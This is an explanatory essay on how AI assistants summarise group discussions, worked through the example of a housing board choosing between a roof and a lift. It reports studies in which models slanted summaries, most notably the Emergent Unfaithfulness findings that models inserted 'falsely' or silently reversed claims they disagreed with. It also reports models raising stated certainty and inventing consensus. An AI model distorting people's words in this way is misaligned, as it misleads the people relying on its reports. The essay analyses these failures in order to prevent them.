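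The summaries represented left-of-centre parties better than others, most clearly when Claude models wrote them. With Phi-4, the gap appeared only in the hierarchical summaries, because the one-step summaries had dropped too many speakers from every party. The difference was mostly inclusion bias. The summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers had said, but they did not misrepresent the other parties more often. The comparison adjusted for speaking order but not for topic or style, so it doesn't establish that the models preferred left-wing politics. Summaries can also underrepresent minority opinions, whatever their politics.

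The board's chat is much shorter than a parliamentary debate, and current models are stronger than any of these five, so order bias is probably a minor problem here and the board could skip the grouping step. Extracting each member's position separately is still worthwhile, because it gives each member an entry to check.

### Emre and Ben, faithfully and with a slant

Suppose Emre's only message this week is: "I'd go for the roof, as long as we keep £10,000 back. If the leak gets worse we'll need an emergency levy, and some households already pay late." Ben has written: "The lift breaks down most months. Mrs Hall can't manage the stairs from the fourth floor, so when it's out she's stuck." Extraction gives the following.

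| | Emre | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The leak and the cost of an emergency | The unreliable lift |
| Position | Replace the roof, on condition that £10,000 stays in reserve | Replace the lift |
| Argument | A worse leak would mean a levy, and some households already pay late | It fails most months, and Mrs Hall cannot then leave her flat |
| Proposal | Keep £10,000 back | None beyond the new lift |
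| Quotation | "as long as we keep £10,000 back" | "when it's out she's stuck" |

A faithful recap might read:

> Emre would replace the roof as long as the board keeps £10,000 in reserve. He says a worse leak would force an emergency levy, and some households already pay late. Ben would replace the lift. He says it breaks down most months, and Mrs Hall, on the fourth floor, cannot manage the stairs, so she is stuck whenever it fails.

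Here is a slanted one:

> Emre backs the roof. He warns that a worse leak would force an emergency levy on households, some of which already pay late. Ben feels the lift should come first because it is unreliable.

Ben could not point to a false sentence in the second recap, yet it helps the roof in four ways.

- A stronger or weaker verb. Emre "warns", which suggests a real danger, while Ben merely "feels".
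- A dropped condition. Without the reserve, Emre looks like a firm vote for spending £55,000.
- A reason left out. Mrs Hall has disappeared, and with her the best argument for the lift.
- Unequal length. Emre gets 23 words and Ben gets 11, though each had 30 in the faithful version.

Equal length is only a rough guide, since some members have more to say. Counting each member's conditions and reasons is better. For example, the slanted recap keeps both of Emre's reasons but only one of Ben's. Even a faithful recap can give a proposal extra weight, because the restated version may become an anchor for later discussion.

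A summary can also omit the reporting verb. *DIAL-SUMMER*, a catalogue of errors in dialogue summaries, includes "viewpoint distortion", in which the narrator assumes that what a speaker said is true. If the assistant knows only that Ana reported a surveyor's opinion, writing "The roof will last two more winters" would be an example.

Models produce several of these slants without being told to. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, between 12.5% and 75% of the rewrites changed how certain the sentence sounded. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Another model judged the rewrites, and the human raters who checked its judgments often disagreed with one another, so some of these shifts are debatable.

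A procedure that rewrites everything several times can make statements sound more certain than they were. When one Claude model paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round. Either way, the model that writes the final recap should be given the original quotations, not just summaries of summaries.

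Models also slant summaries when they think the speaker is wrong. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what the model believed. Some models changed "confirmed" to "claims" or inserted "falsely", and some reversed the claim without saying so. Every model summarised the version it disagreed with less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Asking a model to reason before it summarised often widened the gap, which is a good reason to ask for the summary directly.

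When simply asked for a summary, the models reproduced political and ideological claims almost intact because they had no firm beliefs about them. Whether the lift should come before the roof is also a matter of opinion. The risk of distortion is greater if Chen makes a factual claim, such as that insulation will stop the leak. The assistant should report this as Chen's view, in his or her own terms, and leave it to Ana to object.

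Khairy and colleagues studied the mistakes assistants make when people ask them about a meeting. They used a search that learned which kinds of question caused failures, and collected 1,049 failures from three models. The most common type, at 27.3%, was overconfident paraphrasing, in which the assistant turned a vague remark into a definite claim. In another 16.0% of failures the assistant credited the wrong speaker, in 13.4% it presented a tentative discussion as a decision, and in 4.0% it got someone's reasons wrong.

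Stronger models failed less often. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions, against 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Everyday failure rates should be lower, since the search looked for difficult questions. But all three models did worse on informal product meetings than on parliamentary sessions, and the board's chat is more like the product meetings.

A second model can check the recap for slant before anyone sees it. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* supplies suitable questions, such as whether the summary omits a "may" or presents a tentative idea as fact. When Khairy and colleagues planted errors in correct answers, their AI judge caught 97.9% of the swapped speakers but only 78.6% of the altered numbers. An ordinary program should therefore check every sum of money in the recap against the chat.

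### What speaker confirmation costs

Checking thirty words takes Ben less than a minute. The more serious drawback of asking him is false reassurance, because people approve summaries they should have corrected.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political questions (*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*). An AI then wrote its own version of each paragraph from the person's rating, bullet points or full text, and the writers had to make any edits needed for it to reflect their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, and mostly made small changes. Readers who didn't know about the AI still rated the writers of the AI versions as more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and less angry (by 3.7).

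Warning the writers about such distortions didn't make them edit more, and Röttger and colleagues call human review "at best a weak safeguard". Telling the AI to preserve the writers' stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. Choosing the least distorting of several drafts reduced it by 54.6%, but fewer writers then preferred the AI's version to their own.

These were persuasive paragraphs rather than short recap entries, and the distortion was smaller when the AI had the writer's full text. But most writers preferred the AI's version to their own, which suggests a weakness in asking people to confirm their entries. Ben will probably object if his entry leaves out Mrs Hall. He is less likely to object if it makes him sound more certain than he was, and the recap would then mislead the rest of the board.

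People can even approve the opposite of what they said. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral issues and used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of the statements they had just rated. When asked to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the view they had rejected. In a later study, *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants did not correct 39% of the altered answers.

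Board members will probably do better than this. In Hall's study, people caught more reversals when they had strong views on the statement, and politically active people were better at catching changes to statements about topical issues. Ben has also been arguing about the lift all week. Still, the assistant should show him his original messages beside the entry so he doesn't have to rely on memory.

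Many people will not reply. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of the same name where AI agents write opinions on their users' behalf. Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised one, which could mean that the opinions were accurate or that nobody checked them. For *'If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up'*, a study of hospital staff, researchers sent summaries to all 17 participants and received no requests for changes. They did not take this as agreement, and the board shouldn't take silence that way either. If Emre doesn't answer, the recap can mark his entry "not checked by Emre".

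Confirmation therefore also helps diligent members most. Emre, who posts once a week, is the most likely to miss a dropped condition. A specific question may work better than a general request to check: "You made the £10,000 reserve a condition. Is that still in this entry?" *Interviewee Transcript Review* (Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe, 2009) recommends something similar for correcting research interviews, after some interviewees in the study admitted they had not read their long transcripts carefully.

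### Correcting a summary or rewriting the record

In the same study, Hagens and colleagues sent 51 people in the Canadian health system transcripts of what they had said, and 16 returned changes. Those 16 corrected 39 transcription errors but also reworded 204 passages, removed 39 statements and added 43 new ones. Most of the revised transcripts no longer matched the person's original words.

This may be acceptable in research, since interviewees have a right to withdraw their words, but in a group decision others have already replied to those words. If Emre could quietly delete his condition from the recap, Dita would not know he had set one. However, people sometimes express themselves badly, and refusing all clarifications would hold Emre to a clumsy sentence he typed on his phone.

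Low and colleagues suggest asking people who edit an entry whether they mean "my agent got this wrong" or "I have changed my mind". The board could use the same distinction. If the assistant made a mistake, the member corrects the entry, and the correction has to match the messages already in the chat. If the member wants to clarify, add or withdraw something, they post a new message, and the recap links to both the old and new messages.

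For the Thursday recap, the assistant could send out the entries privately at noon and accept corrections until six. The board would first have to amend the assistant's role specification, which allows private messages only for invitations and requests to rephrase. If Ben had said "most months" and the assistant had written "sometimes", he could correct it. To change it to "every week", he would have to say so in the chat, where Ana can ask to see the repair bills.

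## Summarising where the group as a whole stands

Members will want a line at the top of the recap about where the board stands, and that line can mislead even if all five entries below it are accurate. On Friday, after Dita changes her mind, the assistant might write, "The board broadly agrees that the roof should come first, while noting concerns about accessibility and heating costs." Three of five members back the roof, which is a majority but not broad agreement. Ben and Chen want to spend the money on something else, but their opposition appears only as "concerns". Emre's condition about the reserve is left out.

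A reader could trace every part of that sentence to a message in the chat, but the compression creates a false impression. A short text has room for whatever comes up most often, so the roof gets the main clause. Mrs Hall and the heating bills come up once each, so the model groups them under "concerns", which could mean almost anything. This can do more damage than an error in one entry, because a busy member may read only the top line, and Chen may give up on insulation if everyone else seems to agree.

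*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical accounts, traces false consensus to models' tendency to look for one coherent story. If one source puts the casualties of a war at 15,000 and another at 1,500, a model that averages them produces a number neither source supports. Telling the model to preserve conflicts improved its attribution and its reporting of disagreement. The board's prompt should include such an instruction but shouldn't depend on it, because instructions don't always work. Cunningham's team found that telling models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on order bias.

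### DeliberationBank

Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test of how summaries treat minority opinions, reported in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). For each of ten questions, such as whether to accept more refugees, they collected opinions from 300 Americans and had five models summarise samples of them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary for how well it reflected that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The 3,000 opinions and 4,500 people's ratings form a dataset called DeliberationBank.

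The team then used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. It scored summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1:

- OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- xAI's Grok 4
- DeepSeek-V3.1, with and without reasoning
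- eight sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3

Their overall averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. None of these models is newer than 2025, and current ones may do better.

To study minority opinions, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the US, and how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries were less representative of those who said yes than of everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When they compared randomly chosen groups instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

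A gap of 0.08 is bigger than it looks, because it corresponds to about 0.6 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale and slightly exceeds the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. But the prompt asked only for "an overall summary", without mentioning minority views, and told the models not to give the number of participants. The results therefore show what models do by default, and a better prompt might narrow the gap.

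### Two minorities that hardly overlap

People who call themselves a minority are guessing what others think, so the team also looked for unusual opinions statistically. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers picked the 10% of answers least like their neighbours. Summaries represented these worse too, by 0.03 on tariffs, 0.04 on AI and 0.036 on average across the original ten questions.

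The two methods picked out mostly different people, with fewer than 10% of those in either minority belonging to both. The published figures imply that about 18 in every 1,000 people were in both minorities on the tariff question, compared with about 12 expected by chance. One person who claimed to be in the minority wrote that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, as many others had. Another, whose view was statistically unusual, thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, but did not feel in the minority.

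Neither method identifies which views few members hold. On tariffs, the software compared supporters only with other supporters and opponents only with other opponents, so it could detect an unusual reason for a position but not that few people held the position. Both methods might miss a lone supporter with ordinary reasons. In a small group, counting the members who hold each position is safer than waiting for dissenters to identify themselves or for software to find them.

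### How far to trust the judge

Many developers ask a general-purpose model to grade summaries. Zhu and colleagues had several models rate summaries that people had also rated, then measured the correlation between the two sets of ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. No model exceeded 0.4 on any of the four qualities, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged about 0.20. The trained judge, DeliberationJudge, reached about 0.48. After seeing five rated examples, GPT-5 reached 0.37 on how well a summary represents an opinion, compared with 0.47 for DeliberationJudge.

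However, the trained judge's correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23 on two questions it had not trained on, so it would probably be of little use in a dispute about a roof.

This also affects the minority results, because the judge produced those scores and nobody checked them against the people concerned. A judge that has mostly seen ordinary opinions might give unusual ones low marks whatever the summary contains. The people whose ratings it learned from had not contributed to the summaries either, so they were rating how well a summary reflected someone like them, and could not say whether it included what they had written. The direction of the gap is plausible and consistent across models, but its exact size deserves less confidence. (The same work is sometimes cited for a different flaw. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) credits it with showing that the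 order of opinions affects summaries, but its appendix reports no meaningful order effect in the two models it checked.)

### A real consultation

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, examined the government's published summaries of Canada's 2025–2026 consultation on its AI strategy. The government used several language models to classify the responses, with human review, and drew on the output when drafting its report, so any distortion could come from the models or the officials.

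Mahajan took 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust in AI, and measured how close each was in meaning to the nearest sentence of the official six-sentence summary. The average was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. Six randomly chosen responses used as the summary would have scored higher, at 0.565 and 0.579. Style may explain part of the gap, since one citizen's comment tends to resemble another's more than it resembles official prose.

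The study classes 16.9% of people on education and 15.3% on trust as "effectively excluded", meaning that they scored more than one standard deviation below the average. These totals mean little, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies below that point. The differences between groups are more informative. Among critics of classroom technology, 78.6% fell below the cut-off, as did 88.1% of people who distrusted technology and its oversight. Nobody who wrote about workforce skills did.

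Dissent doesn't always disappear, though. Only 0.7% of a group labelled as sceptical about AI in education fell below the line, compared with 50.2% of a group that wanted to build trust through transparency and regulation. The measure also doesn't distinguish omission from generalisation. If someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", the score drops although the point is arguably still there. Such softening can harm a decision as much as omission does, as with Mrs Hall and "accessibility concerns".

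Length mattered too. The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than comparable longer ones, which is bad news for people like Emre.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, is more optimistic. It argues that AI tools can combine thousands of contributions while preserving minority positions "that would otherwise be submerged". Both views can be right, because a summary that weakens a critic's point still helps the critic more than comments that nobody reads. This reasoning doesn't apply to the board, since anyone can read five people's messages.

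### Agreement that members only think they have

A summary can be accurate even when the members wrongly believe they have agreed. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before starting work. The manager means an old piece of software, but the engineer studies its modern successor. The transcript contains no sign of disagreement for a summariser to report.

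One remedy is to have a model read the transcript and write a few multiple-choice questions about what the group has decided, which each participant answers alone. If two people choose different answers, they may have a disagreement they didn't know about. In 18 real working meetings with 43 participants, a small model trained for this task found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants confirmed as genuine and previously unvoiced, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4.

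Asking a model to list hidden disagreements on its own works less well. On invented conversations with planted disagreements, GPT-5.4 scored 32 out of 100 when asked to list them and 49.5 when given multiple-choice questions, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. It scored 82 when the researchers also showed it each speaker's private goals and assumptions, because most of the information it needed was not in the transcript.

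Before the assistant records that three members back the roof, it could ask: "The roof would leave £5,000 in the fund. Should the board go ahead, or wait until it can keep £10,000?" Ana and Emre might well answer differently. The options offered can steer people, so the assistant should include only those that members have raised, plus "something else". Hiding all answers until the deadline keeps members from copying each other.

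If Emre doesn't answer, the assistant should not guess for him. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared real discussions with simulated ones in which AI agents started from the participants' beliefs. The simulated groups reached agreement too often.

### Fixing the picture before writing it

In all these summaries, the model combines people's views as it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) separates combining from writing. One model reads film reviews and records whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects, such as plot and pacing. A formula then combines the critics' verdicts into a collective one, and a language model turns the result into prose.

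The formula comes from belief merging, a branch of logic about combining sources that contradict each other. It considers every possible set of answers and selects the one closest to the members' own:

D(ω) = f( d(ω, K₁), d(ω, K₂), …, d(ω, Kₙ) )

Here ω is a possible collective picture, with a yes or no on every question, and K₁ to Kₙ are the answers of the n members. The distance d, known as the Hamming distance, is the number of questions on which the picture and a member differ. The function f combines these distances into one number, D, and the rule selects the picture with the smallest D. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) defines one version in which f adds the distances and another in which f takes the largest.

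Suppose the board also has to settle three unrelated questions: whether to allow dogs, lock the bike shed at night and hold meetings online. Ana, Dita and Emre say yes to all three (+,+,+), while Ben and Chen say no to all three (−,−,−).

| Collective picture | Distance from Ana, Dita and Emre (each) | Distance from Ben and Chen (each) | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three yeses (+,+,+) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
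| Two yeses, one no | 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| One yes, two noes | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Three noes (−,−,−) | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

Minimising the total distance selects (+,+,+), with a total of 6. Minimising the largest distance instead leaves six mixed pictures tied at 2, three with a single no and three with a single yes. Aghaebe's team average tied results, which here would give 0.5 on every question.

Minimising the largest distance protects Ben and Chen from complete defeat, but it describes the board's position poorly because it can produce a result nobody wants, such as dogs and a locked shed but no online meetings. The rule also ignores how many people hold each view, and would produce the same tie if 99 people said yes to everything and one said no to everything. A refinement called GMax, which *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (2014) uses alongside the sum, compares the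 largest distances first and then the next largest. In the board's case it would choose the pictures with two yeses. This takes some account of the majority's size, but nobody holds any of those pictures either. Such a rule might help in looking for a compromise, rather than in summarising what the board thinks now.

### Majority voting by another name

The version of merging that Aghaebe and colleagues tested adds up the distances, so the total is the number of disagreements on the first question, plus the number on the second, and so on. If the questions are independent, siding with the majority on each one makes this total as small as possible. Their statement that merging balances conflicting evaluations "rather than collapsing disagreement through majority voting" is therefore wrong for this version.

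*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) shows more generally that whenever the majority's answers are consistent with one another, minimising the total Hamming distance selects exactly those answers. This method can differ from majority voting only when the questions are logically linked and the majority's answers are inconsistent. The film study placed no constraints between its seven aspects, so its merge amounts to a majority vote on each.

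The next step loses the minority opinion because the prompt for the writing model contains only a 1 or a 0 for each aspect. If 48 critics like a film's pacing and 46 don't, the model receives the same 1 as if all 94 had liked it.

Merging seems to have scored well for preserving disagreement partly because it gave the Llama models a shorter and easier task. In the main results, GPT-4.1 graded each summary from 0 to 10 on whether it showed critics disagreeing. The smallest Llama model scored 1.18 when combining the reviews directly and 6.55 when they were merged first. But in a full example that the paper prints, both Llama models had responded to the raw reviews with programming instructions instead of a summary. Merging hardly changed the scores of two Qwen models, and GPT-5's score fell from 6.66 to 5.35. The grader may also have mistaken contrasts between aspects of a film for disagreement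 between critics, as in a sentence like "strong performances cannot rescue a thin plot".

The method sensibly uses a rule to determine where the group stands before the model writes anything. Members can then inspect the rule, and the model has less freedom to invent a consensus. But the rule should produce counts, and the model should receive those counts.

The model should not do the counting either. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested prompts that told models to work out how many reviews were on each side before summarising them. On one measure of unfairness, where lower is better, this improved GPT-4o mini's score from 30.8 to 27.3 but worsened GPT-4o's from 28.4 to 29.5 and a small Llama model's from 28.0 to 33.9. Results were better when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and larger models generally gained more. All these models are now old and newer ones may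 do better, but an ordinary program can count five confirmed positions without error.

### A reporting format for the board

Counting gives the same weight to a mild preference and a desperate need, so the report also has to cover how strongly members feel. The assistant should ask them this rather than infer it from tone. In the Canadian consultation, responses with more assertive wording scored about 0.02 higher for coverage, so forceful writers already have an advantage. Members can also say whether they could accept each option that isn't their first choice.

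Suppose the board answers a poll on Friday, and Emre names only his first choice. The report might look like this, with options in alphabetical order so that the leading option doesn't automatically come first.

| | Insulation, £40,000 | Lift, £60,000 | Roof, £55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | 1 of 5: Chen | 1 of 5: Ben | 3 of 5: Ana, Dita, and Emre if £10,000 stays in reserve |
| Could accept it | 1: Dita | 2: Chen, Dita | 1: Chen |
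| Could not accept it as it stands | 2: Ana, Ben | 1: Ana | 1: Ben |
| Has not answered | 1: Emre | 1: Emre | None |
| Strongest reason for | Saves each household about £150 a year (Chen, Wednesday) | Mrs Hall cannot leave her flat when the lift fails, which is most months (Ben, Wednesday) | Water comes into two flats, and Ana reports that a surveyor gives the roof two more winters (Ana, Tuesday) |
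| Strongest reason against | Gets wet and stops working under a leaking roof (Ana, Tuesday) | A worse leak would mean an emergency levy, and some households already pay late (Emre, Monday) | Mrs Hall would still be stuck whenever the lift fails (Ben, Wednesday) |
| Reply to the objection | Dita agrees with it (Friday) | None yet | None yet |

Each name and day in brackets links to the original message. The line at the top can then read, "Three of five members prefer the roof, one of them on a condition. Ben could not accept it as it stands." A program can fill in this line from the table, which avoids the risk of a model writing "broadly agrees" instead.

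The people on each side choose their own strongest reason, so the assistant can't leave out Mrs Hall. If Ana, Dita and Emre can't agree on one, the table can show two, and it can then show two for each of the other options as well.

The assistant's report should not combine the answers about acceptance into a total score. One person may answer "could not accept" where another would report only mild annoyance, and anyone who expects the assistant to add up points has a reason to exaggerate. If the report shows each answer with the person's name and reason, the others can judge for themselves how much weight to give it.

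The table has a row for replies because members can have their concerns recorded and still not feel heard. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with junior and senior members, juniors said they felt there was less room for their own concerns when the group didn't respond to counterarguments. If the reply cell under the roof is empty, the majority can see that Ben is still waiting for an answer.

Naming dissenters suits this board, since everyone has already argued in the open. Where people fear the consequences of being named, the report could say "one member" instead. This would require changing the role specification and dropping the link to the original message, which would reveal the author. The member can approve a paraphrase, and the report can state that the source is withheld at their request. This offers little protection in a group of five, where the others can guess the author.

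A summary for a larger group can replace the names with counts, but it should still list any position that only one person holds, because a lone dissenter's view is otherwise the first to be cut when space runs out.

Links to people's original words help in both small and large groups. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about public comments. Its instructions require the model to cite numbered comments for every claim, describe both sides where comments conflict, state when the evidence is insufficient, and not invent votes or names. However, the model receives only ten comments, retrieved by a search. If the search misses the one objector, the model can follow every instruction and still report no conflict, so the board's assistant should work from all five entries.

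Links also show only where the included material came from. In the Canadian education summary, 76.7% of the key phrases matched something participants had written, yet the views of most critics of classroom technology were far from every sentence in it. Beth Simone Noveck argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026) that people should be able to contest how a summary represents them, as well as trace its claims to the evidence. To contest a summary, they need to know what it left out. The assistant can keep a second list showing where each position, condition and reason in the members' entries appears in the report. Anything missing from the report is listed at the bottom under "not included", where its author can ask for it to be restored.

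## Recording commitments and detecting contradictions

The board's Friday table lists Emre as supporting the roof, provided that £10,000 stays in reserve. The fund can't cover both the roof and the reserve. If nobody does the sum before the vote, the roof may win with the help of a vote Emre wouldn't have cast had he known.

An assistant could catch contradictions by keeping a commitment record, a running list of what each person has publicly asserted or agreed to, what each commitment is based on and whether it still stands. It is harder to avoid flagging people who have only disagreed with somebody or changed their minds.

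### What counts as a contradiction

| Case | Board example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within one person | Emre wants a £55,000 roof and £10,000 left over from £60,000 | Ask Emre |
| Disagreement between two people | Ana would replace the roof, Ben the lift | Report both positions |
| Revision | On Friday Dita says she now backs the roof | Update her entry |
| Drift in a stance | Ben writes that the lift must come first, later that it should come "soon", and later still "next year" | Ask before a vote |
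| Drift away from the question | A discussion of the emergency levy turns into an argument about fining late payers | Ask the group whether it wants to return to the question |
| Decision with a withdrawn premise | The board chooses the roof because it has two winters left, and then the surveyor corrects the figure | Tell everyone |

Ana's roof and Ben's lift can't both go ahead, so the definition of a contradiction needs a limit. Both statements must come from the same person, or both must be decisions of the group. Otherwise the assistant would flag every disagreement, and disagreements are why the board is meeting. (A group can also contradict itself when each of its members is consistent, which calls for a different remedy.)

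Emre's contradiction is harder to detect than it looks because it depends on four statements: he wants the roof, he wants £10,000 in reserve, the roof costs £55,000, and the fund holds £60,000. Any three of these are compatible. Logicians call such a set a minimal unsatisfiable subset. An assistant that compares Emre's messages two at a time, without the prices, will miss the problem, but an ordinary program can do the arithmetic. Showing Emre all four statements also helps him see that he could resolve the contradiction with a cheaper quote, a bigger fund, a smaller reserve or a different project.

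To tell a revision from drift, the assistant has to decide whether a position changed and whether the person announced the change. For the first decision, it can use the labels in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) for comparing two positions by the same participant: unchanged, adjusted (the reasons or qualifications differ but the main conclusion remains), changed in its conclusion, or impossible to judge. The paper's instructions include the rule that "politeness is not stance change", so if Ben writes "fair point, Ana", that does not count as a concession.

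Small shifts in a person's position are the most difficult to judge. *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations with planted faults, gives the example of a "primary factor" that later becomes "one of several factors". A person who makes this shift may have changed their mind, softened their tone or never meant the first version literally. The assistant can't tell which from the wording alone, so it has to ask or say nothing.

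### How the record works

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a record of this kind to check whether a language model's next message still rests on what the conversation has established. A language model, called the interpreter, sorts each message into one or more of eight operations, and an ordinary program, called the symbolic engine, then updates the record.

| Operation | What the speaker does | Board example |
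|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reports a fact | Ana says water comes into two flats |
| Hypothesize | Proposes an explanation or an option | Chen proposes insulation |
| Support | Gives a reason for something already proposed | Chen adds the £150 saving |
| Undermine | Gives a reason against it | Ana says wet insulation stops working |
| Revise | Withdraws or reverses a claim | Dita drops insulation |
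| Expand awareness | Raises something nobody had considered | A member mentions the £20,000 repair |
| Resolve | Settles the matter | The board votes |
| Question | Asks something | Dita asks what would be left in the fund |

The engine records each claim in its own entry, with the speaker, the time, the entries it depends on and a status of active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. Undermining an active claim changes its status to weakened, and revising a claim changes its status to abandoned. The engine keeps abandoned entries, so members can look up why they set an option aside.

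The engine can then answer two questions without a language model. To find out whether a claim still has its support, it follows the links down to everything the claim rests on, directly or indirectly. The claim passes only if all those entries, and the claim itself, are active or resolved. To find out what a withdrawn premise affects, the engine follows the links upwards:

X₀ = { α : β ∈ Dep(α) }

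Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ ∪ { α : Dep(α) ∩ Xₖ ≠ ∅ }

Here β is the withdrawn premise and Dep(α) is the list of entries that α depends on. The first round collects every entry that depends directly on β, the next adds the entries that depend on those, and so on until a round adds nothing. The engine only reports the collected entries, so any decision among them stays in force until people change it.

The later rounds matter because the first round alone produced the complete list in 13 of 64 test cases with known links, while the full search did so in all 64. But GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain of claims, and 61 when it saw the whole case. A language model could probably trace the links in a five-person chat just as well. The record is useful to the board mainly because members can read and correct it.

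### A decision with recorded dissent

To test the method on a decision with no right answer, He and colleagues wrote a 19-turn conversation. In it, a software team has six weeks to build a feature that lets several people edit a document at once. Alice leads the product and has the final say, Bob is a senior engineer, and Carol works on the editor.

Bob warns that six weeks is too short to write the feature from scratch. Carol suggests two existing libraries, Yjs and ShareDB, and says she has already tried Yjs. Bob objects that Yjs stores every edit. If people work on a document for months, the stored data could grow to 10 to 50 times the size of the text, and switching later would take six months. Alice replies that their documents are short and that people edit them for only a few days. Bob thinks there is an 80% chance that Yjs is fine for current use, but the plans for the second quarter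 include long-running documents. Nobody has confirmed those plans, so Alice chooses Yjs and agrees to reconsider if they go ahead. Bob accepts this but wants it on record that he thinks the choice is short-sighted.

The record links Alice's decision to three assumptions: documents are short, editing comes in bursts, and nobody has confirmed the long-running documents. It lists Alice as committed to the decision and Bob as dissenting in favour of ShareDB.

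A week later, the company confirms the long-running documents. This makes the third assumption false, and the search returns one entry, the decision. The team now has a reason to compare Yjs with ShareDB again, starting from Bob's figures. It doesn't need to reconsider writing the feature from scratch, because it rejected that option for lack of time and the deadline hasn't moved.

The decision in the example depends on a gap in the record. Midway through, Carol proposes running Yjs through a central server, and this is recorded as a new option. Bob's worry about stored data applies equally to the old and new versions, but it is recorded only against the old one. Alice chooses the new version, which the engine's rules allow only because it has no recorded objection.

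Most groups make decisions that somebody objects to, so the board needs a different rule, under which a vote settles the matter and any remaining objections appear beside the result. The assistant also has to file each objection under every option it affects. Mrs Hall's situation, for example, is a reason for the lift and against the roof, so if the record lists it only under the lift, the roof will look unopposed.

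### The board's roof decision

Suppose the assistant asks Emre about his sum, and he says £5,000 is enough because no other large bill is due this year. On Sunday the board votes three to two for the roof. Alice could decide alone, but the board decides by majority, so each vote for the roof needs its own entry.

| No. | Entry | Source | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surveyor's report is accurate | Ana, Tuesday | |
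| 2 | The roof has two more winters | Ana, Tuesday | 1 |
| 3 | Water comes into two top-floor flats | Ana, Tuesday | |
| 4 | Insulation fitted now would get wet | Ana, Tuesday | 3 |
| 5 | No other large bill is due this year | Emre, Saturday | |
| 6 | Vote for the roof | Ana, Sunday | 2, 3 |
| 7 | Vote for the roof | Dita, Sunday | 4 |
| 8 | Vote for the roof | Emre, Sunday | 3, 5 |
| 9 | Decision to replace the roof | Board, Sunday | 6, 7, 8 |
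| 10 | Dissent: Mrs Hall will still be stuck whenever the lift fails | Ben, Sunday | |

If the surveyor admits to a mistake, entry 1 no longer holds. The first round of the search finds entry 2, the second adds Ana's vote, and the third adds the decision. Dita's and Emre's votes are unaffected. If a £15,000 bill for the drains arrives, entry 5 no longer holds, which affects Emre's vote and the decision.

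For entry 3, the search returns all three votes if the £20,000 repair would stop the water. The board may believe it chose the roof for several independent reasons, but every vote depends on the leak. It would help the board to know this before it spends £55,000.

The method treats every reason as essential. Without entry 2, Ana's vote fails the check, although water still comes into the flats and she might well vote the same way. Only Ana can say which of her reasons her vote depends on, so the assistant should ask her whether the news changes her vote rather than announce that the decision has lost its basis.

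The engine also treats each reported observation as true for everyone until somebody contradicts it. This suits engineers reading error logs, but on the board it would turn whatever Ana says about the surveyor into an established fact, so the record should attribute the claim to her.

### How reliable the record is

Claude Sonnet 4 interpreted the software team's conversation best, with an F1 score of 0.85. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds. The model labelled 63% of messages completely correctly, so about seven of the 19 messages would have at least one labelling mistake.

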